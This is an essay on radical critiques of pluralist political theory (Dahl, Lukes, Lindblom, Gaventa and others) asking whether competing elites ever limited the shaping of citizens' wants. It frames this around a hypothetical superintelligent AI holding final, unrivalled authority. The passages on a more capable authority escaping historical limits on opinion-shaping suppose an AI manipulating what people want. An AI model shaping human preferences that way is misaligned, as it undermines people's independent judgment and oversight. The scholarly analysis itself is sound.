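# Radical critiques of pluralism: did competing elites ever limit the shaping of what citizens want, and what follows for a superintelligent authority without rivals?

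## What pluralists claimed about competition among elites

Pluralism is the view that competing groups share power in a democracy and that none of them prevails on all issues. American political scientists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, largely from studies of city government, and it became the most widely accepted account of power in the United States. Pluralists also claimed that parties, companies, unions and newspapers all influence what people want or believe (preference shaping), but that no single one of them can control this while they compete. If this is true, an authority without rivals lacks a check that democracies have. This would apply above all to a superintelligent AI with final power to act and a mandate to follow people's considered views. Three radical critics, the sociologist Steven Lukes, the political scientist Charles Lindblom and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci,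 give reasons to doubt that the check ever worked. Elites who compete over policy may share deeper assumptions, and together they may shape the wants they claim to serve. How much the loss of rivals would matter depends in large part on whether the pluralists or these critics are right.

### The ruling elite and Dahl's test

The pluralists were arguing against two books, which Lukes (2005) summarises in *Power*. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills held that a small number of people occupied the command posts of the big corporations, the state and the military. He thought that occupying these posts mattered more than any particular use of them, because a failure to act could have larger consequences than a decision. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter studied a city of half a million that he called Regional City. He described leaders who settled policy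 among themselves and used their hold over luncheon clubs and fraternal organisations to keep public discussion away from anything they had not approved. Hunter also reported that the top leaders mostly agreed on "the big issues related to the basic ideologies of the culture", which is close to what the radical critics later argued.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, answered both men in a 1958 article. He found it astounding that neither had looked at a range of specific decisions to see who won them. A researcher could strictly test for a ruling elite, he argued, only under three conditions:

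1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. The researcher has a fair sample of important political decisions on which this group wants something different from every other likely group.
3. On those decisions the group regularly gets its way.

The second condition, which requires cases of disagreement, is the most important. Dahl needed such cases because a group that gets its way only when everyone else wants the same thing has not shown that it rules anybody. But the condition also excludes every case in which the group has already led the others to share its view, so the test could not detect an elite that shaped opinion thoroughly enough.

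Dahl's allies had a reason for accepting this drawback. Nelson Polsby argued that once an analyst may assign "real" interests to a class, the analyst can dismiss any disagreement from its members as false consciousness, and then no observation could prove the theory wrong. For Polsby, people's interests were the policies they preferred. Anyone who claims that people have been led into the wrong wants has to answer this objection. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a leading critic of Dahl, complains that the 1958 article turned a dispute about who rules into a dispute about method. That is partly fair, though Dahl did go on to do the fieldwork he had demanded of others.

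### What Dahl found in New Haven

The fieldwork became *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a magazine review of the book, Dahl used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone who took part in decisions between 1955 and 1959 on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he noted who had proposed the winning option, who had blocked someone else's proposal, and whose proposal had lost. He scored these as successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential.

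Different people prevailed in different areas, and Dahl concluded that New Haven had no ruling elite. In Domhoff's summary of the findings, the mayor and his aides initiated proposals, while the downtown business community seldom did but could often block those that hurt it. Dahl found plenty of inequality in money, education, social standing, popularity and control over jobs and information, but he called these "dispersed inequalities" because no one group had all of these resources.

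Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, a critic who prefers Marxist class analysis, gives a fair statement of the theory that grew out of such work. Many elites compete, with little overlap between them. Most people have some political resource, and no single resource, money included, confers excessive power. Groups that feel strongly enough about an issue can get a hearing. Dahl and Lindblom called the resulting system polyarchy, their word for liberal democracy as it actually exists, with elections, parties and civil liberties. In a 1967 textbook Dahl credited it with taming power, winning the consent of all citizens in the long run and settling conflicts peacefully. (Lindblom later moved a long way from this position.)

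Dahl's study of New Haven is good evidence that no single group dictated city policy over everyone's objections, but much weaker evidence about how opinion was formed. The mayor and his aides devised new programmes and then persuaded business, Yale and the general public to support them. Dahl's tabulation counts this as a success for the mayor but doesn't record where the public's approval came from. Dahl knew that this approval could be shaped from above. He wrote in the same book that "leaders also shape preferences", and that nearly all adults had gone through some indoctrination at school. Lukes remarks that *Who Governs?* is subtler than Dahl's statements about method, which gave him no way to use what he had noticed.

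### Schumpeter's competition for votes

The pluralists took their idea of democracy from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who was far more pessimistic about public opinion than they were. *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (Schumpeter, 2006), first published in 1942, defines democracy as an arrangement for reaching political decisions in which individuals gain the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote". In his view, the voters' role is to produce a government, not to decide the issues, which he thought they were incapable of doing.

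He argues that people's wants become less definite the further a matter lies from daily life. People have fairly definite wants about their families, their trade or their township, because they know the facts at first hand and suffer for their mistakes. On national and foreign affairs they have likes, dislikes and stock phrases, and they put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Groups "with an ax to grind", whether professional politicians, business interests or idealists, can therefore shape the popular will and, within very wide limits, even create it, so students of politics mostly find "not a genuine but a manufactured will".

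Schumpeter compared the technique with advertising, but he thought consumers could test what they were told more easily than voters could. A picture of the prettiest girl in the world cannot keep up the sales of a bad cigarette for long, because smokers find out that it is bad. Voters can rarely try out a war or a tariff at moderate cost, and even afterwards the effects are hard to interpret. He granted that the technique has limits and that the public may come to sensible views given time. But he argued that history is a series of short-run situations, and that leaders can take people step by step into something they do not really want before they reach those views.

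For Schumpeter, competition lets voters dismiss a government. He did not say that it protects their opinions from the politicians competing for their votes, and his comparison with advertising suggests that it does not, since rival advertisers all try to influence what people want. Pluralists who wanted to keep his definition and still claim that citizens have some control over policy needed a further argument.

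### How rivals are supposed to limit shaping

The most compact version of that argument comes from an opponent, Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*. He explains that, on this theory, leaders create opinions as well as respond to them, but rivals keep challenging them for the public's support. Each citizen therefore hears from several conflicting sources, and no one group can easily "engineer consent". This argument combines several mechanisms, which have different weaknesses.

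The simplest way competing elites can limit one another is by exposing each other's falsehoods. When a party misleads voters, its opponents have both a motive to find out and a platform to say so. This should work best on claims that people can check. It does little against slanted framing, and nothing against an assumption the opponents share.

Competing messages can also cancel out, even if neither side is truthful. A voter who hears from one party that a tariff will ruin the town and from the other that it will save the town may not move far toward either view. This requires the two campaigns to reach the same people with roughly similar force. Dahl's dispersed inequalities matter here because if the same people held money, office and control of information, the opposing campaign would be too weak to offset theirs. Pluralists argue that a group short of money may still have numbers, public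 standing or a friend in the mayor's office.

Dahl also held that elections give most citizens a moderate degree of indirect influence, because elected officials keep constituents' preferences, real or imagined, in mind when they choose policies. A leader who must face the voters again has good reason to find out what they would punish. But this restrains the leader's choice of policy, not attempts to change what voters want. A leader who can easily change voters' minds has no need to change the policy. Elections therefore protect people's wants only where shaping them is hard, and rivals make it hard by spending money and effort pushing the other way.

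All of this depends on rivals who disagree, yet Walker points out that several leading pluralists had come to see agreement among elites as democracy's main safeguard. David Truman, writing in 1959, hoped for a "consensus of elites" in which the leaders of parties, unions and trade associations would defend democratic procedures, and with them the basic structure of society, against demagogues. Agreement among elites not to abolish elections is valuable. But on any matter where elites agree, exposure and cancelling both stop, because nobody has a reason to supply the opposing message. How much damage this does depends on how far the agreement extends beyond democratic procedures, and the pluralists did not settle that. Nor did they show that the mechanisms worked where elites disagreed. According to Walker, they assumed that consent was difficult to engineer.

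### A present-day defence

Nick Cowen, Eric Schliesser and Aris Trantidis expect less from competition than the older pluralists did, which makes their position harder to refute. In *Democracy as a competitive discovery process*, published online in 2025, they grant that voters are largely ignorant, that politicians are opportunists and that many political systems have only two serious contenders, but they argue that two are enough. They compare politics to the market for digital platforms. Zoom took a significant share of video calls from Microsoft and Google during the pandemic, although textbook theory predicts that dominant platforms will stay dominant. A dominant firm can misjudge what its users will want next, and a competitor profits when it does. Parties likewise watch polls, protests, lobbying and election results for signs of discontent and act on them, because the other party will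 if they don't. Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis accept a duopoly only if newcomers can break it, so they favour easier ballot access for third parties and want politicians to stop drawing electoral districts.

Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that a political entrepreneur, their term for the leader who assembles a winning platform, responds to the public's preferences when necessary, while "shaping them when possible". They also say that competition in markets and in politics partly remakes the people it serves, and they quote the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1922 that economic wants are products of the economic process itself. They are therefore defending responsiveness, meaning that rulers notice anger and disappointment and have a reason to do something about them. Responsiveness is valuable, but it is compatible with the parties having jointly produced many of the wants they respond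 to. The paper is a theoretical argument with no data of its own, and the Zoom case is evidence only that people leave a product once they have tried a better one, the same point Schumpeter made with his example of a bad cigarette.

### The second face of power

Soon after Dahl's book appeared, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a different objection. Pluralists counted winners and losers on the issues that came up for decision, but didn't ask why only those issues had come up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and political procedures, which they had earlier called the second face of power. Their example comes from a study of a small town, Springdale, where school administrators had real grievances but prudently kept quiet. They knew that rural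 values prevailed there, that the town settled all its business by unanimous vote and that nonprofessionals held most of the leading posts. No one defeated the administrators, so a researcher who listed the town's decisions would have found nothing to record. Two parties can compete hard over the safe issues in such a town, and counting the winners will make it look pluralist.

Pluralists and their critics disagreed about what citizens' silence meant. Polsby thought it was a mistake to assume that quiet citizens, especially the poor, had grievances they had not expressed. Walker replied that nobody could take Black Americans' low participation for contentment after a long history of violent repression. He was surely right, but Black citizens who stayed away from the polls out of fear knew what they wanted, as did the Springdale administrators. The harder case is people who don't complain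 because they have come to accept their situation.

Bachrach and Baratz had trouble describing that case with their own definitions. They held that one person has power over another only if the two disagree and the second gives way for fear of a penalty. On this account, a sentry who shouts "halt" has authority, not power, over a trained soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, however the soldier came by that belief. They saw the difficulty, and cited Orwell's Big Brother, who demands love as well as obedience, as a gruesome example of power that turns into authority. By their definitions, then, the relation stops counting as power once the brainwashing has succeeded. They were inconsistent about manipulation, where people comply without realising that anyone has asked anything of them. In their text, it involves a conflict of values, but in their table of examples it does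 not.

Pluralists objected that a nondecision is a non-event and so cannot be observed. Bachrach and Baratz first replied that a researcher can observe the submerged grievance and the pressures that keep it down. They conceded more in their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, where they wrote that if a researcher finds no open or hidden conflict, the presumption must be that people agree with the way things are. They thought observation could not show whether this agreement was genuine, and suggested that the problem might be one for a philosopher. Lukes regards this as a retreat. He asked why anyone should rule out in advance that power can prevent conflict by securing consent, and he built his own account of power on that possibility.

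## Lukes: power that works by shaping what people want

Lukes published *Power: A Radical View* in 1974 and enlarged it in 2005 and 2021. He argues that Bachrach and Baratz, like the pluralists, missed the most effective use of power, which is to prevent conflicts by shaping what people want. Lukes calls this the third dimension of power. It leaves people without a grievance because they can't imagine an alternative to their position, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it. He thought the methods were mostly mundane: control of information, the mass media and the way children grow up.

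### One definition, three views

In the 1974 text, Lukes says that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests. He argues that this idea underlies all three views of power in the debate. The views differ over what B's interests are, and therefore over what counts as a conflict between A and B.

| View | What counts as conflict | What counts as interests |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralist (one-dimensional) | Open disagreement over decisions | The policy preferences people show by taking part in politics |
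| Bachrach and Baratz (two-dimensional) | Open disagreement, and hidden disagreement that never reaches a decision | Those preferences, plus grievances that the political system ignores |
| Lukes (three-dimensional) | Open, hidden and latent conflict | What people want now, and their real interests: what they would want if they could choose independently of the power over them |

Suppose a mill owner pays very low wages. If the workers demand more and lose, a pluralist will recognize the owner's power. If they want more but keep quiet for fear of dismissal, Bachrach and Baratz will recognize it too. If they think the wages are fair because the owner's school and newspaper have taught them so, only Lukes will recognize it. He would call the conflict between these contented workers and their employer latent, meaning that it would break out if the workers became aware of their interests.

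Under his 1974 definition, if A changed what B wanted and their interests did not conflict, Lukes classed this as influence, not power. In 2005 he called the definition a mistake. He now holds that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use, and that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. Power that works against people's interests, which he calls domination, is only one kind. On this view, an authority that shapes people's views benevolently may have a great deal of power, though the 1974 definition would not count that shaping as power.

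### The counterfactual and the mechanism

Any claim that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have done, thought or wanted something different. If A and B openly wanted different things and A won, an observer can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Lukes suggests that this is one reason so many theorists insisted on visible conflict. Where nobody disagrees, the researcher has to find other grounds for claiming that B would have thought or acted differently, and must also identify how A prevented it.

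Neither is enough on its own. A newspaper may print its owner's opinions for decades, but its readers may have already held them. And people in one town may demand less than people elsewhere for reasons unrelated to anyone's power, such as their religion or age.

Lukes thinks researchers can find evidence for the counterfactual, though it will always be indirect and never conclusive. They can look at periods when the apparatus of power weakens, as it did for the Czechs in 1968, and at what subordinate people do when a way out opens. His example of the second is the Indian caste system, which many people regard as a sincere consensus on values that outsiders happen to reject. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and copying Brahmin rites, although in theory the system forbade it. Lukes concedes that someone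 who climbs a hierarchy may be accepting it. He puts more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality. The most notable recent conversion was to Buddhism, under B. R. Ambedkar in 1956.

The conversions are good evidence that many Untouchables did not want to be Untouchables, but much weaker evidence that anyone had shaped their wants beforehand. A person who leaves at the first opportunity may have resented her position all along and kept quiet out of fear, an effect of power that Bachrach and Baratz had already described. To establish the third dimension, a researcher would also have to show that people once accepted their position, and that their acceptance depended on something the powerful did or failed to do. Lukes concludes that power had led the lower castes to internalise their status, but he does not show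 this.

### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Lukes's main example is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which Matthew Crenson asked why dirty air had not become a political issue in many American cities. Crenson showed that differences in pollution and population could not by themselves explain this. He also compared East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962.

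East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the city and was responsible for its prosperity. Crenson argued that for a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, the executives nodded sympathetically, agreed that pollution was terrible and did nothing either way. One activist thought a fight would have achieved more. The issue got onto the agenda only when federal or state action threatened. Even then, on Crenson's account, the company influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it, mostly through its reputation.

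Crenson then tested his ideas on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to gain ground as an issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about it. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, since clean air is not the kind of specific benefit a party machine seeks. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party helped the issue, because it would use it to bargain for industry's influence. A few firms pay for pollution control while the benefits are spread thinly over everybody, so opponents have far more reason to act than supporters do. Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with industrial growth tended to ignore dirty air, which counts against the pluralist belief that issues rise and fall independently.

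These results are suggestive at best. Lukes says in a note that Crenson's highest correlation was 0.61 and most were between 0.20 and 0.40, and concludes that the evidence supports the hypotheses only weakly. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, a factor correlated at 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation between cities, and one correlated at 0.40 accounts for 16 per cent. Crenson also identified the powerful by reputation, and Lukes accepts that this led Crenson to neglect more impersonal explanations, such as that some forms of American city government are badly suited to dealing with air pollution.

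Gary is also a doubtful case of shaped wants. Lukes places the study on the borderline between Bachrach and Baratz's view and his own. Crenson argued that local institutions affect what people choose to care about, but in Gary he mainly documented an issue that nobody raised. He could assume that the residents would rather not be poisoned, which makes the counterfactual easy to accept but also means that US Steel may never have changed what they wanted. They may have wanted clean air but wanted their jobs more. Lukes made his argument conditional on pollution control not causing unemployment, and in 2005 he wrote that if the steelworkers had to trade clean air against jobs, only nationwide controls could reconcile the two. Their silence might then have been a sensible response to a choice that no single city could escape, though East Chicago also depended on steel and still acted on pollution.

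The comparison is awkward for Lukes in another way. East Chicago, which had several large companies, dealt with its air pollution thirteen years before Gary, which had one. This is consistent with Crenson's conclusion that pluralism does not guarantee an open political system. But it suggests, as far as a single pair of cities can, that one dominant power keeps an issue off the agenda more thoroughly than several do.

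### Polsby and Wolfinger on non-events

Polsby spelled out the pluralists' objection to studying non-events. For every event, he wrote, infinitely many alternatives did not happen, and a researcher needs some rule for deciding which of them matter. He accepted studying outcomes that a significant number of residents had wanted and failed to get, and he thought the method Dahl used in New Haven had a reasonable chance of capturing these. He objected to outside observers choosing outcomes without regard to what the residents wanted or did, because their choice was likely to prejudice the findings.

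Raymond Wolfinger, another of Dahl's allies, saw a problem with theories that predict how people would behave if others left them alone. When people behave differently, someone may have exercised power over them, or the theory may be wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

Lukes replied that the difficulty of proving an exercise of power is no reason to conclude that there was none. That is correct, but it does not help anyone do the research. His better reply was that a failure to act can have definite consequences, which a good comparison can reveal. People in Gary were silent about dirty air for a long time, while people in a similar position next door in East Chicago objected, so Gary's silence is not an arbitrary choice from an infinity of non-events. The comparison also partly answers Wolfinger, because the theory that people object to being poisoned unless something stops them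 did hold in East Chicago.

The strength of this reply therefore depends on the comparison. Where the same institutions have influenced a whole country, there is no place like East Chicago for comparison, and the reply does not answer Wolfinger's question. These cases matter most to the radical critics, since an assumption that all the elites share will usually have reached everybody.

### Gaventa's mining valley

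In 2005 Lukes praised a study by his former student John Gaventa as a fine example of the analysis he had called for. In *Power and Powerlessness*, first published in 1980, Gaventa (1982) examined the Clear Fork Valley, a poor mining district that crosses the Kentucky-Tennessee border. *Extending Gaventa*, a later conference paper, reports that a multinational corporation, the American Association, held most of the land and coal. Gaventa asked why people stayed quiet, or appeared to, amid such glaring inequality, and under what conditions they began to rebel.

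Gaventa's design closely followed Lukes's two requirements, judging by Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of anonymous study notes on the opening chapter. He proposed to trace the history of the apparent consensus, to see whether the residents had chosen it or the powerful had produced it, and to trace how the ideas of the powerful reached the powerless. For the counterfactual, he would look at times when power weakened and compare similarly deprived groups who lived under different power relations. If he could show neither a mechanism nor a counterfactual, he would have to accept that the quiet might reflect real agreement. This rule answers one of Polsby's complaints because it allows a result that would count against the theory.

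Gaventa later summed up his findings under Lukes's three headings. Over time the elites shaped decisions about the valley's resources to their own advantage, kept issues that affected their interests off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance. The chapter notes describe how these effects reinforce one another. People who lose repeatedly come to expect defeat and stop trying, which leaves the winners free to strengthen the barriers and beliefs that protect them. This mechanism is more credible than propaganda alone because it starts from experience. But a miner may learn that protest is useless without coming to think that the company deserves its land.

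Gaventa has since become more cautious about how little resistance there was in the valley. In conference remarks titled *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) called it a useful criticism that he might have missed resistance which people hid from researchers as well as from elites. He also recalled that many homes he visited decades earlier displayed pictures of John F. Kennedy, Franklin Roosevelt and the union leader John L. Lewis. People who hang up a union leader's portrait presumably still believe that miners and owners can have opposed interests. After activist researchers documented who owned the land, small groups in places that mining interests had tightly controlled grew into two large community organisations. Some residents did challenge the companies once they had information and allies. That supports the claim that something had held them back, but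 it does not settle whether they had wanted less before or had only lacked the means to act.

Mining has now largely disappeared from the valley, but Gaventa and Schwartzman found in *Power and Just Transitions*, a later book on the valley, that old forms of power remained as coal declined and new ones emerged. The valley is therefore not a clean test of what people want once the old power has gone.

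*Lukes on power*, a blog essay on the 2005 edition, criticises Lukes for analysing the word "power" more than the social mechanisms behind it. A reader commented that Gaventa had supplied those mechanisms, and for one valley he probably had. But the valley had a single dominant landowner and Gary had a single dominant employer, so Lukes's two best cases come from places where elites hardly competed. They show how people can come to stay silent under one dominant power, but leave open whether rival elites could together produce the same silence.

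### Power through inaction

On Lukes's account, a group of rivals could exercise power without conspiring. US Steel exercised power in Gary largely by failing to act, and Lukes argues that inaction counts whenever a particular action would have had identifiable consequences. The powerful party also doesn't need to know what it is doing, as long as it could have found out. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know of the danger, because they could have taken steps to discover it. By the same test, cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. Groups and institutions can exercise power too, provided that their members could have organised to act differently. Where they could not, Lukes speaks of structure instead, because he thinks the point of locating power is to hold somebody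 responsible.

*Power and luck* (2012) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, and luck as what would have happened without one's intervention. By his definition, an owner whose workers believe in low wages for their own reasons is merely lucky. Lukes answers that when people serve someone's interests without that person intending it or intervening, this may be among the most effective and insidious forms of power, though it may not be.

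Clarissa Hayward thinks Lukes leaves too much out. In *Nobody to shoot* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), a written debate between them, she argues that people who study power should also evaluate social constraints that no particular agent is responsible for, if the constraints are unequal and people could remedy them. This seems right for the shaping of wants. Parties, newspapers and schools may pass on an assumption because they hold it themselves, and it would be hard to say which of them was responsible for everyone else accepting it.

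### When either influence would have been enough

Lukes's distinction between "effective" and "operative" power helps here, although he introduces it for any two agents and not for elites in particular. A's power over what B thinks is effective when A's intervention makes the difference. If A does something sufficient to change B's mind, and A1 at the same time does something else that would also have been sufficient, A and A1 each exercise operative power. B would still have changed her mind if only one of them had kept quiet, but not if both had.

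Competing elites could shape people's wants in this way. For example, two parties might fight bitterly over taxes while both tell voters that prosperity depends on keeping private investors happy. To find the parties' power over this belief, a researcher has to ask what voters would have believed without either party. A researcher who imagines removing only one party at a time will find the same belief both times and conclude that neither party has any power over it.

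If each party's message is enough to sustain the belief, abolishing one party leaves the belief unchanged. Adding another would matter only if it disputed the shared assumption. On taxes, by contrast, the parties push opinion in opposite directions, so removing one could move it a long way. But losing a rival matters even for the shared assumption. With two parties, if one changes its message, voters still hear the old one from the other. A single remaining party could change the message and, with it, possibly the belief.

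The argument holds only if each influence is sufficient by itself to sustain the belief. If it takes both parties, each has effective power over the belief, and losing either party would weaken it. Which situation real elites are in is an empirical question, and the evidence from Gary and the Clear Fork Valley does not bear on it. Lukes set aside the problem of identifying operative power as "a whole issue in itself".

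### How complete such power can be

In 2005 Lukes denied that power of this kind can be total, though a reader of his 1974 text could easily conclude that it might be. He wrote that third-dimensional power always bears on particular areas of experience and, outside fictional dystopias, is never more than partly effective. He contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who wrote in 1964 that politicians and the suppliers of mass information were promoting a "one-dimensional" thought, whose formulas became hypnotic through endless repetition. Lukes points out that people can consent to power and still resent how its holders use it. They can also be shrewd about how they live with an illusion. He borrows an example from the feminist philosopher Susan Bordo: women who diet or have cosmetic surgery are often well aware that the culture is sexist or racist, but they also know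 that conforming to it brings benefits.

If Lukes is right about this, some dissent will remain for a newcomer to take up even when elites share an assumption. But his grounds are historical. Apart from examples like Bordo's, he relies on Foucault's observation that power meets resistance and on Spinoza's remark that political skill had never completely controlled opinion because individuals were always full of their own ideas. Spinoza was describing what rulers had managed by the seventeenth century. Lukes could add three hundred years of cases, but they all involve human rulers and institutions using human means of persuasion, and he gives no separate argument that a far more capable authority would meet the same limit.

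## Lindblom: citizens who ask for what elites wish to give

Gary and the Clear Fork Valley each had one dominant company. Charles Lindblom argued that whole democracies, with many competing elites, produce a similar silence on the questions that matter most to business. This was surprising given his earlier work. He and Dahl had made their names together with *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953). According to the introduction to a 2000 interview with him, Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, his work of the 1960s suggested that if one group gained too strong a bargaining position, another would generally form to restore the balance.

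### How a pluralist changed his mind

In 1976 Dahl and Lindblom wrote a new preface to their book, which Manley quotes at length. In 1953 they had predicted that Americans would come to accept the valid parts of socialist thought, and they now admitted they had been wrong. The distribution of income and wealth had hardly changed in two decades. They partly blamed an "irrational commitment" to private ownership, which Americans had not reached by publicly weighing its advantages. They also gave up a central pluralist claim, writing that business was not an ordinary interest group and that it was a serious error to describe American politics as a competition among such groups.

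If the commitment was irrational, its origin needs explaining, and Lindblom offered an explanation in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, published in 1982, he called the radical model of politics badly flawed but told his colleagues to stop ignoring it. *Inquiry and Change* (1990) is about the damage elites do to people's ability to think about society at all.

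### Why governments accommodate business

One of the main arguments in *Politics and Markets* concerns what Lindblom called the privileged position of business, and it does not involve preference shaping. Hans Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business* that companies in a market economy decide where to build, which technology to use, how to organise work and how much to invest. Jobs and growth depend on these decisions, and high unemployment can bring down a government. But the government can't order companies to invest. It can only offer inducements, such as subsidies, tax breaks, infrastructure and favourable laws. Officials who understand this will often defer to business without being "bribed, duped, or pressured". The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared the situation to Catch-22, because democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when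 it doesn't.

Blokland's example is the Tesla factory in Brandenburg, a German state of two and a half million people. Its Social Democratic ministers took on the rezoning, the clearing of 300 hectares of forest and the moving of a railway station, and they had to win over residents who objected. The economy minister tweeted about the "atmosphere of mutual trust" at a meeting with Elon Musk. But Tesla did not get everything it wanted. It had planned to start production in July 2021, but environmental reviews and residents' appeals delayed the plant's opening until March 2022.

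Business would hold its privileged position even if every voter thought independently. Voters could want a tax on capital, elect a party that promised one, and then watch the party back down when companies stopped investing. They would still know what they had wanted and that they had lost.

### Circularity

Lindblom thought that such clashes were rarer than they should be. He cited research showing that many things voters wanted never became policy because they conflicted with business interests. But he expected voters to demand far more than they did, including redistribution of income, control of monopolies and a say in how companies are run. Part of his explanation was that business influences the voters as well as the government. *Charles E. Lindblom*, an encyclopaedia entry, quotes his summary of the result: even in democracies the masses are "persuaded to ask from elites only what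 elites wish to give them". He called this circularity, and it works in four steps:

1. Companies have large funds, an organisation that already exists for other purposes, and easy access to officials who know them.
2. They spend these resources on parties, election campaigns, advertising and teaching materials. Much of this presents private enterprise as inseparable from democracy.
3. Voters give up demands that business would resist, or never form them.
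4. Parties compete for votes by answering the demands that remain.

Suppose 60 percent of voters, if left alone, would want employees to elect half of every company's board, but years of business messages reduce this to 35 percent. Two honest parties that follow the polls will both drop the proposal. Anyone who compares policy with public opinion will conclude that the majority got its way. Competition between the parties makes this outcome more reliable, because a party that ignored the polls would lose.

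Lindblom thought that only a small part of the message comes openly from business. The rest reaches people through news stories, films, political speeches and conversations. It mostly confirms what people have heard since childhood, which is presumably much easier than changing their minds. Social class also shapes opinions, even without any message. People who hope to rise, or hope that their children will, tend to adopt the opinions of the class they want to join, including its belief in private property and great fortunes.

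Lindblom's degree of confidence is less clear. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he presented the closed circle as a possibility that needed serious investigation, yet he also described core beliefs as the product of a "rigged, lopsided competition of ideas". By 2000 he said flatly that elites largely shape people's preferences. In February 1978 the oil company Mobil bought a large advertisement in *The New York Times* to object to the book. Lindblom asked to reply, and the paper told him that he would have to buy an advertisement too, which he could not afford. This shows how unequal the means of persuasion can be. But the book also won a major prize from the American Political Science Association, and *The New York Review of Books* called it excellent, so the message that Mobil disliked did reach people, at least those who read such reviews.

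Lindblom worried much less about the equivalent circularity in consumer markets. Danny Reviews' *The Market System*, a review of his later book of that name, reports that he thought sales campaigns "not very threatening" to consumers' control over companies and treated political circularity as a separate problem. Schumpeter had drawn the same contrast between consumers and voters.

In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Sean Ingham (2016) doubts that elite influence on opinion defeats popular control. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank but has no views on interest rates. The autocrat still controls monetary policy, because the banker would obey if the autocrat formed a view. Citizens likewise control policy if it would change when they changed their minds, whatever the source of their opinions. Ingham accepts that this might not amount to popular rule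 if some group had dominating control over opinion rather than mere influence, but he sees no reason to expect such control where politics is genuinely competitive. Lindblom would answer that politics is not competitive on the most basic questions.

### Grand issues and secondary issues

Lindblom called these basic questions grand issues. His list included the private enterprise system, the autonomy of corporations, the existing distribution of income and wealth, close consultation between business and government, and limiting union demands to what companies can profitably bear. Competition is real on all other issues, which are secondary. Industries fight each other over tariffs and subsidies, parties disagree about tax rates, and business often loses. On grand issues Lindblom found almost no competition, because business tries to keep them off the agenda and the other elites have little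 wish to raise them.

He supported this by noting that opinions on sex, marriage, manners and dress had changed greatly, but nowhere did voters call for more central planning or a more equal distribution of income and wealth. The same people, using the same newspapers and schools, had changed their minds where business had little at stake but not where it had a great deal. This is suggestive, but the two kinds of opinion differ in other ways. For example, a couple can live together unmarried without waiting for anyone else, but nobody can try out a new economic system alone. Manley also cites contrary evidence from a 1964 survey, in which ordinary Americans supported economic equality more than the elites did. The survey does not directly contradict Lindblom's claim that the masses vote much like their elites, but it suggests that some people wanted more equality and had no party offering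 it. If so, their wants were intact and the failure lay in what the parties offered.

A critic could also suspect that the distinction could never be proved wrong, since Lindblom could move any question that parties start to fight over to the secondary list. He did at least publish his list, so readers can check. Britain is a difficult case for him because Labour governments nationalised coal, rail and steel after 1945, which put private ownership at the centre of electoral politics. Reviewing *Politics and Markets* in 1979, Cedric Sandford wrote that British unions seemed to control output and employment as much as business did, and Alan Wolfe pointed to strikes and to the large communist parties of Italy and France.

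Lindblom had anticipated the point about unions. He noted that some people blamed unions for Britain's long stagnation, and argued that if these critics were right, market economies need business to be so dominant that even a modest challenge disrupts growth. This is a clever defence of the privileged position thesis, though it makes the thesis hard to refute. It does not support the circularity thesis, because British workers who made demands that companies could not bear had plainly not learned to ask only for what elites wished to give.

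Blokland thinks that later events proved Lindblom right. Union membership in Britain fell from 13 million in 1979 to about 6.4 million in 2021, and the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 100 (complete inequality), rose from 25.5 in 1977 to 35 in 1991. In his view, only one ideology remained after the 1980s, and it was so widespread that hardly anyone noticed it. The figures show that organised labour lost, but not why voters let it happen, and many who voted for Margaret Thatcher in 1979 had just lived through a winter of strikes. The change also implies that the agreement Lindblom described varies with time and place. There was less of this agreement in Britain in 1975 than in 2000, and Lindblom himself thought that Americans were aware of a narrower range of political opinions than Europeans were.

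### Impairment

By 1990 Lindblom was writing less about particular demands and more about what he called impairment, the damage that one-sided messages do to people's capacity to think about politics and economics. In the 2000 interview he argued that every elite tries to keep its position. Violence works but has drawbacks in the long run, so elites turn to persuasion and teach the value of hierarchy, obedience, inequality and trust, and the dangers of doubt. They don't need to conspire, because each has its own reasons to pass on a message that suits them all. Nobody escapes the message, and the elites "too eventually come to believe" it.

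If Lindblom is right about this, replacing the leaders would not help much, because new leaders who grew up with the same messages will probably repeat them. Shaping is also harder to detect when leaders believe what they say, because a historian who searches the archives for a plan will find them saying in private what they said in public.

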